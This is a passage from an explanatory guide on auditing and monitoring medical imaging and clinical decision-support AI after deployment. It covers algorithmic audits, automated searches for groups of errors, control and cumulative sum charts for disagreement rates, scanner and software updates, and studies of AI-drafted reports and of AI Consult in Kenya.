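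The hospital can now state the limitation: "Version 3.2.1 missed 25 of 70 pneumothoraces (36%, 95% interval 26–47%) when the patient was lying flat, compared with 7 of 130 (5%) when the patient was upright." The rate from the fresh sample is the best one to quote. The auditor picked out the pattern in the first audit because it was large, so that audit's figure is likely to be too high.

### The medical algorithmic audit

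These comparisons show only whether the AI does worse in groups that someone thought to examine. Liu and colleagues set out a fuller procedure, which they call a medical algorithmic audit and which either the developer or the hospital can carry out. It has five steps:

1. Scoping: The auditors write down what the AI is for, which patients it covers and what it should improve. They also list any outcome so serious that it should never happen.
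2. Mapping: They trace the route from the patient's scan to the clinician's decision and note what could go wrong at each point. They then score each risk for how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how easily staff would notice it. The combined score only ranks the risks, so that the auditors know which to test first, and is not a measure of safety.
3. Artifact collection: They gather the manufacturer's statement of intended use, descriptions of the training data, earlier test results and a set of cases with known answers. They rarely need the AI's code, because submitting new cases and seeing the results gives most of the same benefit.
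4. Testing: They examine every known error for common features, compare error rates between groups, and try inputs that they expect to cause trouble.
5. Reflection: They decide what the results mean for the use of the AI, write a report and plan the next audit.

Testing is the hardest step to standardise because each product has its own risks. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors choose two sets of groups in advance to compare. One set is based on patient details that most studies already report, such as age and sex. The other is based on clinical knowledge of the task and often requires labelling the scans by hand.

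The paper's pneumothorax example shows why the labelling is worth the effort. The AUC is the probability that the AI gives a higher score to a random scan with the finding than to a random scan without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. One pneumothorax AI had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on X-rays with a chest drain and 0.77 on those without. A drain is the treatment for pneumothorax, so the AI had partly learned to recognise patients whose doctors had already made the diagnosis, and it performed much worse on patients who still needed to be diagnosed.

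Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, applied the procedure to an AI that detects hip fractures. On 400 X-rays, half with a fracture, the AI had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. The comparisons by age, sex and type of fracture showed nothing alarming. A radiologist then looked at all ten of the AI's errors and noticed that abnormal bones kept appearing. The team searched all 400 X-rays for hips with Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone, or a severely deformed joint. They found six, and the AI had been wrong on three, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall.

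The search through all 400 X-rays was essential, because the errors alone could not have shown how many abnormal hips the AI had read correctly. It misread three of the six, but this is very weak evidence of the true error rate, which could be anything from about 12% to 88%. If someone had predicted this pattern beforehand, the probability of such a result by chance would have been about 1 in 5,000. But the radiologist found the group by looking for something the errors shared, and ten errors nearly always share something. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that these results are not statistically reliable, but say the purpose is to discover possible dangers. That is reasonable as long as someone then collects a larger set of abnormal hips. Until then, it is fair to warn that the AI may be unreliable on abnormal bones, but not to claim that it is wrong on half of them.

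The same team also found a difference between sites that would not have been visible from the AUC alone. On 81 X-rays from Stanford University, the AUC was still 0.980, but sensitivity at the original threshold fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The AI still ranked the X-rays well, but the threshold that had suited Adelaide was far too high for Stanford. Auditors should therefore compare sites by their sensitivity and specificity at the threshold clinicians use.

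### Automated searches for groups of errors

Software can look for groups that nobody has thought to label, an approach called slice discovery. A general-purpose image model converts each scan into a list of numbers, so scans that look alike get similar lists. The software then sorts the scans into clusters, usually taking the audited AI's predictions into account. The auditor compares error rates between the clusters and then has to work out what the scans in a cluster with a high error rate have in common.

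Bissoto and colleagues tried this on an AI they had trained to detect enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. The software formed 15 clusters from one set of about 22,000 X-rays, and the researchers tested the AI on a separate set of the same size. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, but only from 80% to 94% across 17 groups based on recorded details such as age, race and image view.

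Part of that wider range comes from the method, because the software used the AI's predictions to form the clusters and so could group the AI's positive calls together. In the least accurate cluster, the AI had called nearly every X-ray positive, so its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 2%. A hospital can learn from this that many of the AI's confident positives are wrong, but not which kind of patient the AI fails on.

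A more informative cluster consisted largely of heavy men, and in it the AI detected about 10% of the enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. The AI also performed badly on a cluster with many pacemaker patients, but the researchers noticed the pacemakers only by looking at the images. Some clusters remained unexplained. Two had similar recorded details, yet the AI's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other. The clusters also changed with the image model. A model trained on medical images produced four clusters associated with lung disease and the general model produced none, so a single search cannot give a complete list of failures.

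The cause of the AI's failures may also be invisible to anyone looking at the X-ray. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped X-rays by the balance of coarse and fine detail in the image signal, which can reflect sharpness, noise and the imaging device. The AI's performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size, sometimes nearly twice as much. The AI often did much worse on the most unusual images, although in a few datasets it did better on them. Neither the patients' recorded details nor the look of the images readily explained the differences. A clinician can't act on a general warning about X-rays with an unusual balance of detail, but software could calculate the balance for each new X-ray and flag the unusual ones.

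Researchers can test software that searches for failures by planting one and checking whether the software finds it. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, trained chest X-ray models with three kinds of planted fault. The software proposed up to five clusters for each model. The researchers took the cluster that best matched the planted fault and checked how many of its ten most typical X-rays belonged to the faulty group. When the fault was a shortage of side views in the training data, the share was 91% for a search that used only the recorded scan details, which include the view, and 62% for one that used only the images. When the fault was wrong labels in the training data, the shares were 36% and 67% respectively, and collecting all the errors did as well as most of the seven searches tested.

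The software also picked out words that were unusually common in the records of the misread X-rays. In the test with wrong labels, the planted fault affected frontal views, and the word "portable" kept appearing. The researchers recognised it as a clue because they knew that portable X-rays are frontal views, but someone who did not know that might have blamed the portable X-ray machines.

People often misinterpret clusters of cases that an AI gets wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 computing students looked at groups of everyday photographs that an AI had often misread, and described where they thought it failed. The researchers then tested 136 of the descriptions on new photographs, and counted a description as correct if the AI was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on photographs that matched it. Only 51% of the descriptions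 were correct. The share was 73% and 49% for clusters from two search tools, and 35% for random selections of errors.

Students' descriptions were no more reliable when they fitted most of the photographs in a cluster. A description that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs on display was right 60% of the time, about the same as for all the clusters from the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools pick out the failures within a category and leave out the successes. In the same way, a tool could group misread X-rays with pacemakers even if the AI reads most X-rays with pacemakers correctly. The three students who saw each cluster agreed on a description only a quarter of the time. Radiologists might do better with X-rays, but they would still need to test their descriptions on new cases.

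Language models can now do some of the work of finding failures in AI that uses patient records. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke. They had planted one flaw in each of 24 of these models, such as underestimating the risk for a group of patients. GPT-6 Astra could submit invented patients and see the predictions, but could not look inside the models. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, which typically took about 16 minutes each.

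It also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 60% of those reports failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but too small to meet the test's threshold, and 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model at all. A simple script found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for. A hospital could use a language model to suggest groups for testing, but someone would have to check a long list of suggestions.

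### False alarms on chest X-rays

Sometimes an expert can identify a pattern just by looking at what the AI has marked. Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen (2025), in *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, describe a commercial AI's errors on X-rays from patients in Wales, some of whom later had a diagnosis of lung cancer. A consultant radiologist reviewed the false alarms and found that the AI had mistaken several normal structures for nodules:

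- Nipples and breast tissue, which cast soft shadows over the lower lungs.
- The edge of a shoulder blade that overlapped the lung.
- Companion shadows, the faint lines of soft tissue that run alongside some bones.
- Blood vessels pointing towards the viewer, which look like small round spots.

Poor technique caused false alarms too. On one underexposed X-ray of a healthy patient, the AI flagged possible fluid, consolidation and partial collapse of the lung. Heart-monitor leads, wires from chest surgery and nipple markers did not seem to cause errors in the cases shown.

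These examples explain individual errors but don't show how common they are, because the article gives no rates. The radiologist could also use information beyond the image, so some of the shadows may have been easier to dismiss for someone who knew the patient's history. A hospital could use the list to prepare its own audit. Reviewers would take a random sample of X-rays without cancer, record what the AI marked on each one, and calculate false alarms per 1,000 X-rays for each structure.

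Overlap between the shoulder blades and the lungs deserves a separate comparison because staff can reduce it. Radiographers normally position the patient so that the shoulder blades are clear of the lungs. If false alarms are much more common on X-rays with this overlap, better positioning might prevent some of them without any change to the AI.

### Failures that clinicians cannot see

Clinicians' complaints and reason codes are a good source of suspected patterns, but they mostly concern results that clinicians saw and disliked. An example of what these sources leave out comes from the intensive care unit at the University Hospital of Bern, where Noori and colleagues analysed logs from BEACON, an AI that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, for 212 admissions over 114 days.

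Staff had complained that alarms often went off just after a patient arrived, and 16.5% of all alarms in the logs did come in the first hour. The alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later developed organ failure as for those who stayed stable, so the early alarms did little to distinguish the two groups. Doctors are also usually at the bedside then. The hospital stopped sending doctors alarms from the first hour.

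The logs also showed a pattern nobody had complained about, in which BEACON, which relies partly on blood tests, predicted lower risk as the latest results got older. Among patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Noori and colleagues conclude that the AI was partly using a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried.

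No one at the bedside could have spotted this. A doctor can object to a false alarm but has nothing to object to when an alarm fails to sound. A falling score may even make the patient seem to be improving. If the patient then deteriorates, the staff see one unexpected emergency and have no reason to connect it with the age of a blood test or with similar emergencies on other shifts.

BEACON's developers had tested for the problem before launch and found only a minor effect. But their test excluded periods when measurements of blood pressure or lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, were missing, and old results mattered most in those periods. An auditor should therefore check which cases an earlier evaluation excluded before relying on its findings.

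To find this kind of failure, an auditor has to start with the patients who deteriorated, whether or not the AI raised an alarm, and group them by the state of the data it received. In radiology, this would mean starting with patients who later had a diagnosis and comparing the AI's miss rate on complete and incomplete scans. The Bern result is based on thousands of predictions but only 72 patients, and those with old blood tests may have differed from the others in other ways. Even so, a fall from 0.18 to 0.01 is too large to ignore. A hospital could test whether the age of the results caused the fall by changing only the time of the last blood test in a patient's data and running the AI again.

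Clinicians are also unlikely to notice moderate differences in an AI's performance between groups of patients, because each clinician sees only a few cases. BEACON's AUC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. For respiratory failure, it was 0.97 for patients under 50 and 0.82 for those aged 65 or over. But only 64 of the 212 patients were women, and the gap between the sexes was unstable. It reached 0.31 in one 18-day period, which Noori and colleagues attributed to small numbers. A period that short would have included only about ten women. The hospital would need many more patients to determine whether BEACON performs worse for women, and by how much.

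## Tracking the disagreement rate between audits

If a scanner upgrade makes the AI less accurate a week after a quarterly audit, the hospital may not find out until the next audit, almost three months later. Plotting the disagreement rate every month, or every week in a busy department, can shorten that delay without any expert review. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2024) reports that radiology societies advise re-evaluating AI models at least once a year and preferably monitoring them continuously.

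### Setting the limits

A control chart plots a rate over time between two limits that chance alone would seldom cross. The usual limits for a disagreement rate are:

Limits = p ± 3 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

Here p is the usual rate and n is the number of cases in the month. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the rate varies by chance from month to month.

The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example in which the disagreement rate for pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% between audits, and suggests that this could prompt a review of the affected cases. Whether it would cross a three-standard-error limit depends on the size of the hospital:

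| Cases a month | Upper limit | Disagreements at 8% | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5.6% | 32 | Yes |
| 100 | 8.1% | 8 | No |

With 100 cases a month and no change in the true rate, eight or more disagreements would occur in about one month in 95. If the true rate had risen to 8%, the smaller hospital would cross its limit in only about 41% of months, so it would wait two and a half months on average for a signal. If it plotted one point a quarter instead, the upper limit for 300 cases would be about 6%, and a rate of 8% over the quarter would cross it.

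Small hospitals have even more trouble detecting a fall in the disagreement rate. With a usual rate of 3%, the lower limit stays below zero until the hospital has about 300 cases a month, so even a month with no disagreements would not count as a signal. This matters because clinicians who start to defer to the AI will disagree with it less.

The usual rate should come from a period in which nothing important changed, and one month is rarely enough. If clinicians and the AI disagree on 12 of 400 cases in a month, the observed rate is 3%, but the true rate could be from about 1.6% to 5.2%. Six months at the same rate would narrow that range to about 2.4% to 3.8%. A rate from shadow mode is a poor baseline for a live tool, because clinicians' answers may change once they can see the AI's results.

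Three standard errors may seem overcautious, but a hospital seldom has only one chart. A department that tracks ten findings in both directions adds 240 points a year. Limits of two standard errors would produce about 11 false alarms among them, and limits of three would produce fewer than one. (These figures are approximate, and less reliable for rare findings.)

### A separate chart for each direction

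A single disagreement rate can stay level while the AI gets worse. The fictional department in the pneumothorax audit plan had 10,000 X-rays in a quarter, with 240 flagged only by the AI and 60 reported as positive only by the radiologist. That is about 80 and 20 a month. Suppose the vendor then raises the AI's threshold, so that it raises fewer false alarms but misses more pneumothoraces:

| | Usual month | After the change | Limits |
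|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI positive | 80 (2.4%) | 60 (1.8%) | 1.6–3.2% |
| Only the radiologist positive | 20 (0.6%) | 40 (1.2%) | 0.2–1.0% |
| All disagreements | 100 (3.0%) | 100 (3.0%) | 2.1–3.9% |

The total number of disagreements is the same, but the radiologist now finds twice as many pneumothoraces that the AI missed. Only the chart that tracks findings missed by the AI gives a signal.

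### Cumulative sum charts

An ordinary control chart treats each month separately, so it can take a long time to detect a small, lasting change. A cumulative sum chart adds up the deviations from month to month. A hospital with 400 cases a month and a usual disagreement rate of 3% expects 12 disagreements a month. If it wants to detect a rise to 18, it can subtract 15, the midpoint, from each month's count and add the result to a running total. The total never goes below zero, so a run of low counts doesn't delay the detection of a later rise.

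| Month | Disagreements | Rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 13 | 3.3% | 0 |
| February | 10 | 2.5% | 0 |
| March | 17 | 4.3% | 2 |
| April | 20 | 5.0% | 7 |
| May | 16 | 4.0% | 8 |
| June | 19 | 4.8% | 12 |

No month reaches the ordinary limit of 5.6%, but the running total passes its limit of 10 in June. If the underlying rate had not changed, the total would take decades on average to get that high. A rise to 4.5% would take about four months on average to detect with the running total and about seven with the ordinary chart. The total was last at zero in February, so the hospital should look first at what changed around March.

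A second running total, which adds up shortfalls, can detect a fall in the rate. The hospital must choose in advance the size of change it wants to detect. A running total designed for small changes has little advantage when the rate jumps to 8%, so keeping both kinds of chart is sensible.

### Adjusting for the mix of patients

The disagreement rate can also rise because the hospital is seeing more difficult cases. Suppose the AI and the radiologists disagree on 2% of outpatient X-rays and 8% of intensive care X-rays. If one X-ray in six comes from intensive care, the overall rate is 3%. If half come from intensive care during a bad winter, the rate rises to 5%, although the AI and the radiologists are performing as before.

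The hospital can allow for this by calculating how many disagreements to expect from each month's patients. For 200 outpatient and 200 intensive care X-rays, the expected number is 4 + 16, or 20, instead of the usual 12. The chart then shows the difference between the actual and expected numbers. A statistical model can use more details, such as age and sex, to estimate the probability of a disagreement for each X-ray. The expected number is then the sum of those probabilities.

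However, adjustment can hide a real problem. If the AI often misses pneumothoraces in patients who are lying flat, and the hospital starts to treat more such patients, more people are at risk even though the adjusted chart stays level. The hospital should plot the unadjusted rate too. It shouldn't adjust for the scanner or the software version, because giving an upgraded scanner its own expected rate will hide a fault caused by the upgrade.

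### The FAMOS trial

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a simulated trial of continuous monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray AI products at two large NHS trusts. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform. The researchers ran 898 old X-rays through the platform at the first site and 564 at the second. The images stayed at each hospital, and only summary results went to a central dashboard. FAMOS tracked the images, the AI's outputs and how often readers agreed with the AI.

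Four readers at each site, two for each product, took part in ten sessions over three months. In each session they reviewed 18 X-rays with the AI's results on screen and clicked "accept" or "reject". Accepting meant agreeing with every finding, so a product that reported more findings gave readers more reasons to reject its results. To reject a result, the reader had to choose "input data incorrect", "results incorrect" or "result poor quality". None of these options distinguishes a missed finding from a false alarm, so the agreement rate could not show which kind of error readers thought the AI had made.

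At the first site, agreement began at about 72% and showed no trend. At the second, there was a statistically significant rise (p = 0.020), estimated from the statistical model's coefficients as going from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The researchers also kept a cumulative sum for each of the eight readers, and none crossed the limits. One reader at the second site came close to the upper limit, another agreed with the AI less and less, and the other two showed no sustained trend, so the average rise at that site depends on very few readers.

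The paper's abstract suggests that the rise may reflect growing automation bias, but the full text states that the researchers could not distinguish this from justified trust without knowing the correct diagnoses. The fall in rejected alerts in the pulmonary embolism study could also have either explanation. The X-ray readers at the second site were trainee radiologists who fitted the sessions around clinical duties and on-call work, while those at the first site were experienced radiographers with time set aside. Tired readers might accept more results without checking them, but trainees might also have had more to learn about when the AI was right. With an agreed correct diagnosis for each of the 180 X-rays, the researchers could have checked whether readers were accepting more of the AI's mistakes.

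For the AI's outputs, FAMOS used cumulative sums adjusted for age and sex. A model first estimated the probability, p, that the AI would report a given finding in a patient of that age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, each X-ray then changed the running total as follows:

- If the AI reported the finding, the total rose by ln[2 / (1 + p)].
- If it did not, the total fell by ln(1 + p).

If p was 10%, a positive result added 0.60 and a negative one subtracted 0.10. If p was 50%, a positive result added 0.29, because it was less surprising. The researchers used a second total to detect a halving of the odds. They simulated each chart 5,000 times with no real change, and set its limit so that about 5% of the simulations crossed it.

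Most findings at the first site stayed within the limits, but four crossed them. The AI products reported more diffuse upper airspace opacities and mediastinal masses than expected, and fewer calcified aortic arches and unfolded aortas. The researchers acknowledge that some of these signals may be due to chance, because they did not adjust for the number of charts. If the two products had covered 40 findings between them, 80 charts with a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about four signals by chance.

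The image check flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual. Most had a real problem, such as poor positioning or a medical device in view. But the researchers set the threshold so that slightly under 10% of the images would exceed it, so the number flagged is weak evidence of image quality at that hospital. An increase in later months, with the threshold unchanged, would be more informative.

The second site has no results for images or AI outputs because the platform deleted the underlying data after 30 days, before the researchers tried to extract it. A hospital could easily make the same mistake, so it should at least save the monthly counts and limits in permanent storage. The researchers did not deliberately introduce a fault, and neither vendor updated its AI during the trial. The researchers showed that hospitals can run this kind of monitoring, but not how quickly it would detect a real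 failure.

### Scanner and software updates

The effect of the mammography software upgrade described earlier would have been easy to see on a chart of the disagreement rate. Researchers ran the AI on stored mammograms from a Scottish screening service, without affecting anyone's care. Four mammography machines received the new software at different times. Each month, the AI flagged between 8% and 13% of women for recall before the upgrade, and between 24% and 39% afterwards. The first human reader's recall rate hardly changed, so almost all the extra flags would have been disagreements.

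(The figure of nearly 50% in the Royal College of Radiologists' account belongs to a separate problem. It is the share of women the AI flagged at the vendor's original threshold, which was too low for these machines even before the upgrade.)

A chart for the whole service would have shown the disagreement rate climbing in stages as one scanner after another received the upgrade, which could look like a gradual change in the patients. With separate charts, the rate for each scanner would have jumped on the date of its upgrade. A hospital should therefore chart each scanner separately if there are enough cases, and mark the date of every software change on its chart.

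Google's mammography AI also needed its threshold recalibrated, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). It ran on 9,266 cases at 12 NHS sites without influencing care, and the data differed enough from the earlier test data to require the change. Such problems may be hard to predict from published studies. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) reports that most studies of screening AI have tested it at one site with one type of machine.

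A new version of the AI can change its results in ways that a simple disagreement chart would miss. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to software that counts and measures lung nodules on CT scans. Staff noticed discrepancies and compared the two versions on the same scans. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their measurements of a nodule differed enough to change the follow-up. A chart that recorded only whether the AI and the radiologist both found a nodule might have shown little change, because both versions could find at least one nodule in the same patient.

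Running both versions on the same scans is the best check on an update, because any difference must come from the software. The comparison doesn't show which version is right, and the newer one may well be better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) mentions a study of two successive versions of a mammography AI in which the newer one was more sensitive than human readers. If an update like that finds cancers that radiologists miss, disagreements will increase because the AI has improved.

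Hospitals cannot assume that a regulator has examined each new version of a diagnostic AI. In the United States, a manufacturer can agree on a change control plan with the FDA in advance and then make the changes it covers without a new application. Carey's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* reports on work at a Cleveland hospital that reinforced the need for independent checks on these updates.

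### What a rise or fall can mean

The table lists the main causes of a signal and a way to check each one:

| What changed | Why disagreements may rise | Why they may fall | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | It makes more errors, or finds more that clinicians miss | It makes fewer errors, or now makes the same ones as clinicians | Run both versions on the same cases |
| The scanner or its software | The AI copes badly with the new images | The images are clearer, or so poor that both miss the same findings | Chart each machine separately |
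| The patients | More cases are difficult | More cases are plainly normal | Adjust for the mix of patients |
| The clinicians | New staff read differently, or trust in the AI has fallen | They have learned from the AI, or defer to it | Compare locked first answers with final reports |
| Report extraction | New software misreads more reports | New software creates fewer false disagreements | Run both versions on the same reports |

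Several causes can operate at once. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* describes a 2025 study in which the settings used to take a mammogram affected both the AI's and the radiologists' performance. A new scanner may therefore change the clinicians' conclusions as well as the AI's.

A fault in the hospital's IT systems can also change which cases reach the AI. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), images from 4,992 women (29.1%) never reached the AI because an old coding error ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. These women had similar cancer detection and recall rates to the rest, so the loss probably didn't distort the results much. But if intensive care X-rays stopped reaching the AI in the earlier example, the disagreement rate would fall from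 3% to 2%, and the AI might seem to have improved.

To notice such a fault, the hospital should chart the number of cases the AI analyses alongside the disagreement rate. Cook and colleagues, for example, track how often the Mayo Clinic's tools run. deepc's *How to monitor AI in radiology* describes a framework that the diagnostic company Unilabs applies to 15 AI products in seven countries. It covers each product's technical performance, the stability of its results over time and how clinicians use it. deepc has an interest in promoting this kind of monitoring because it sells a platform for running radiology AI, but the three categories are useful. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends monitoring "people, process and product", citing a 2025 paper on the Unilabs framework by Geraldine Dean and colleagues.

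The AI's outputs can give an earlier warning than disagreements because the hospital doesn't have to wait for the clinician's report. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the current distribution of the AI's predictions with the distribution at launch, using Jensen-Shannon divergence. This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

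In their example, a scanner received a software update in week 6 and the divergence passed its limit in week 7. Staff paused the AI, corrected the step that prepares its images, and resumed using it after retesting. The divergence was back to normal by week 10. Venugopal and colleagues also suggest using the AI's uncertainty about each case to decide which to review first. None of these measures can show whether the AI is right. An outbreak of pneumonia, for example, would change the spread of its predictions even if every prediction were correct.

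### Formal tests of performance

The Royal College of Radiologists leaves each department to decide how large a rise should trigger action. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should be stricter and use formal statistical tests with known rates of false alarms and missed changes. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

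Their procedure first tests whether the data have changed. The patients or images may be different, the disease may have become more or less common, or the link between the image and the diagnosis may have shifted, for example because a new guideline changed what counts as disease. If the data have changed, a second test checks whether the AI's performance has fallen by more than a limit the hospital set in advance. If it has, the hospital looks for the groups of patients most affected.

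Separating the first two questions prevents needless alarm, because an AI may cope perfectly well with a new group of patients. The tolerance also makes a difference. Suppose the AI detected 400 of 500 pneumothoraces (80%) at launch and 140 of 200 (70%) in the latest audit, and the hospital can tolerate a fall of 5 percentage points:

z = (0.80 − 0.70 − 0.05) / √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 1.35

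If the true fall were exactly 5 points, the probability of a result at least this extreme would be about 9%, so the hospital could not conclude at the usual 5% level that the fall exceeds its tolerance. It could conclude that sensitivity has fallen, because z would be 2.7 without the tolerance. If the latest audit had included 500 pneumothoraces and sensitivity had still been 70%, the 9% probability would drop to about 3%.

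This example also shows a weakness in the proposal. The test assumes performance is acceptable until the evidence shows otherwise, so a hospital that reviews few cases will nearly always pass. For a tool that could miss a collapsed lung, it would be safer to require evidence that the fall is smaller than 5 points. At the least, the hospital should report the confidence interval with the result. In the first version of the example, the interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to one of about 17, so it doesn't rule out a fall well above 5 points.

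Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely, so Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control the error rate across many tests. They also want separate tests for particular groups of patients.

The greatest difficulty is that testing performance requires correct diagnoses, which are expensive and often arrive late. Dolin and colleagues suggest using substitutes, such as billing codes or early outcomes, or choosing the most informative cases to label. They accept that substitutes can be wrong and can become less reliable over time. They also describe detecting small, gradual declines in performance as an unsolved problem.

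The alternatives also have drawbacks. An AI that keeps retraining itself might adapt to changes quickly, but it also needs a steady supply of correct diagnoses, and auditors would have no fixed version to examine. Bayesian methods can estimate when a change occurred, but not which patients it affected, and they depend on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Dolin and colleagues' tests assume independent cases, so repeat X-rays of the same patient are a problem for them too.

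A department can use control charts every month and run the formal performance test only at audits, when it has expert verdicts. The charts have approximate false-alarm rates, so they partly meet the demand for statistical validity without any labelling.

### Changes the charts can miss

When clinicians can see the AI's results, some of its new errors will never become disagreements. Suppose that radiologists working unaided detect 71% of the pneumothoraces the AI misses, but only 39% when they see its results, the same rates as for cancers in the mammography experiment of July 2026. An update then makes the AI miss 20 more pneumothoraces a month in the fictional department. In shadow mode, the number reported only by the radiologist would rise from 20 to about 34, just above the limit of 33. With the AI's results on screen, it would rise to only about 28, and the chart would give no signal.

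The department can run a fixed set of cases with known answers through the AI every month and after each update. Any change in the results must come from the software or its settings. But because the images are old, they can't reveal a problem with a new scanner or a new group of patients.

The department still has to review agreed cases to find errors that the AI and the clinicians share. It could spread this work out by checking 15 randomly chosen agreed negatives a week instead of 200 at the end of the quarter. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, where 20 of the 9,065 agreed negatives were shared misses, reviewers would find one shared miss about every 30 weeks. If a new scanner raised the number of shared misses to 70, they would find one about every nine weeks, still too slow to give much warning. It would be better to review a large batch straight after a scanner change. Among 500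 agreed negatives from the new scanner, reviewers could expect to find about four shared misses, compared with about one at the old rate.

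## AI that writes free text or reads without a clinician

Disagreement is easy to identify when a radiologist and an AI both say whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax. It is harder to identify when a language model drafts a report or comments on a treatment plan, because the text may be right about one thing, get another wrong and omit a third. If no clinician reads a scan that an AI reports, the hospital has no clinician's conclusion to compare with the AI's.

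### Defining disagreement in free text

Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes an Aidoc tool that writes preliminary chest X-ray reports. The designation speeds up the FDA's review of a product but does not approve it. An auditor can define disagreement with AI-written text in several ways:

- Finding by finding: Software extracts the findings from both texts and compares them. This is closest to an ordinary paired record, but extraction errors can now come from either text.
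- Ranked diagnoses: The record shows where the clinician's diagnosis appears in the AI's list. If the clinician diagnoses a clot in the lungs and the AI lists it third, they agree under a top-three rule and disagree under a top-one rule, so the auditor should choose the rule in advance.
- Edits to a draft: The hospital stores the AI's draft and the signed report, and a reviewer grades the changes.
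- Plan before and after advice: The hospital stores the clinician's plan, the AI's comments and the final plan.

Counting changed words is a poor way to grade edits, because deleting the "no" from "no pneumothorax" changes only one word. *CXR-LLaVA*, a study of an AI that writes chest X-ray reports, instead used four grades: acceptable without revision, acceptable after minor revision, acceptable after major revision, and unacceptable. Radiologists rated 22% of the AI's reports and 12% of the original human reports unacceptable. In a larger study, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers accepted 70.5% of AI-written chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. A department whose reviewers rejected 30% of AI drafts could easily conclude that the AI was very poor if they never rated human reports too.

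The signed report also hides any error that the radiologist accepted from the draft. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes a better check, in which radiologists rated a random sample of colleagues' reports without knowing whether the AI had drafted them. These ratings can show whether drafts make final reports better or worse. To learn how often the AI itself is wrong, the hospital still needs some reports that radiologists dictated before seeing the draft.

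### AI Consult in Kenya

Some of the best records of what clinicians do after receiving AI advice come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In the first version of its tool, AI Consult, the clinician pressed a button to send the visit notes to GPT-4o and receive comments. The system saved the original notes, the comments and the final notes.

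In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these visits. In 917 (62%), clinicians made no changes in response to the AI. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of the AI's responses, and in 67 of these (58%) the harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final notes. The clinicians' original notes had raised a safety concern in 547 visits, and in 118 of these (22%) clinicians wholly or partly removed the risk after reading the AI's advice. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

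That comparison is weaker than it looks. When the investigators rechecked the most serious of the 115 cases, they found that in most the AI had left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. In such a case, a clinician who changed nothing would seem to have adopted harmful advice. An auditor should count advice as adopted only if the clinician moved the plan towards it. If the AI endorsed an error the clinician had already made, the auditor should count the error as shared.

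The second version runs automatically and gives each part of the visit a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can leave their decision unchanged. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits. Some clinicians had the tool, while for others it ran in shadow mode, with its signals hidden from them. The study's main measure of disagreement was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last signal for at least one part was red.

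The rate began at 35–40% in both groups. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. Their rate fell to 20%, while the shadow group's stayed at 40%. Penda needed the shadow group to tell whether clinicians were responding to the alerts or patients had become easier to treat.

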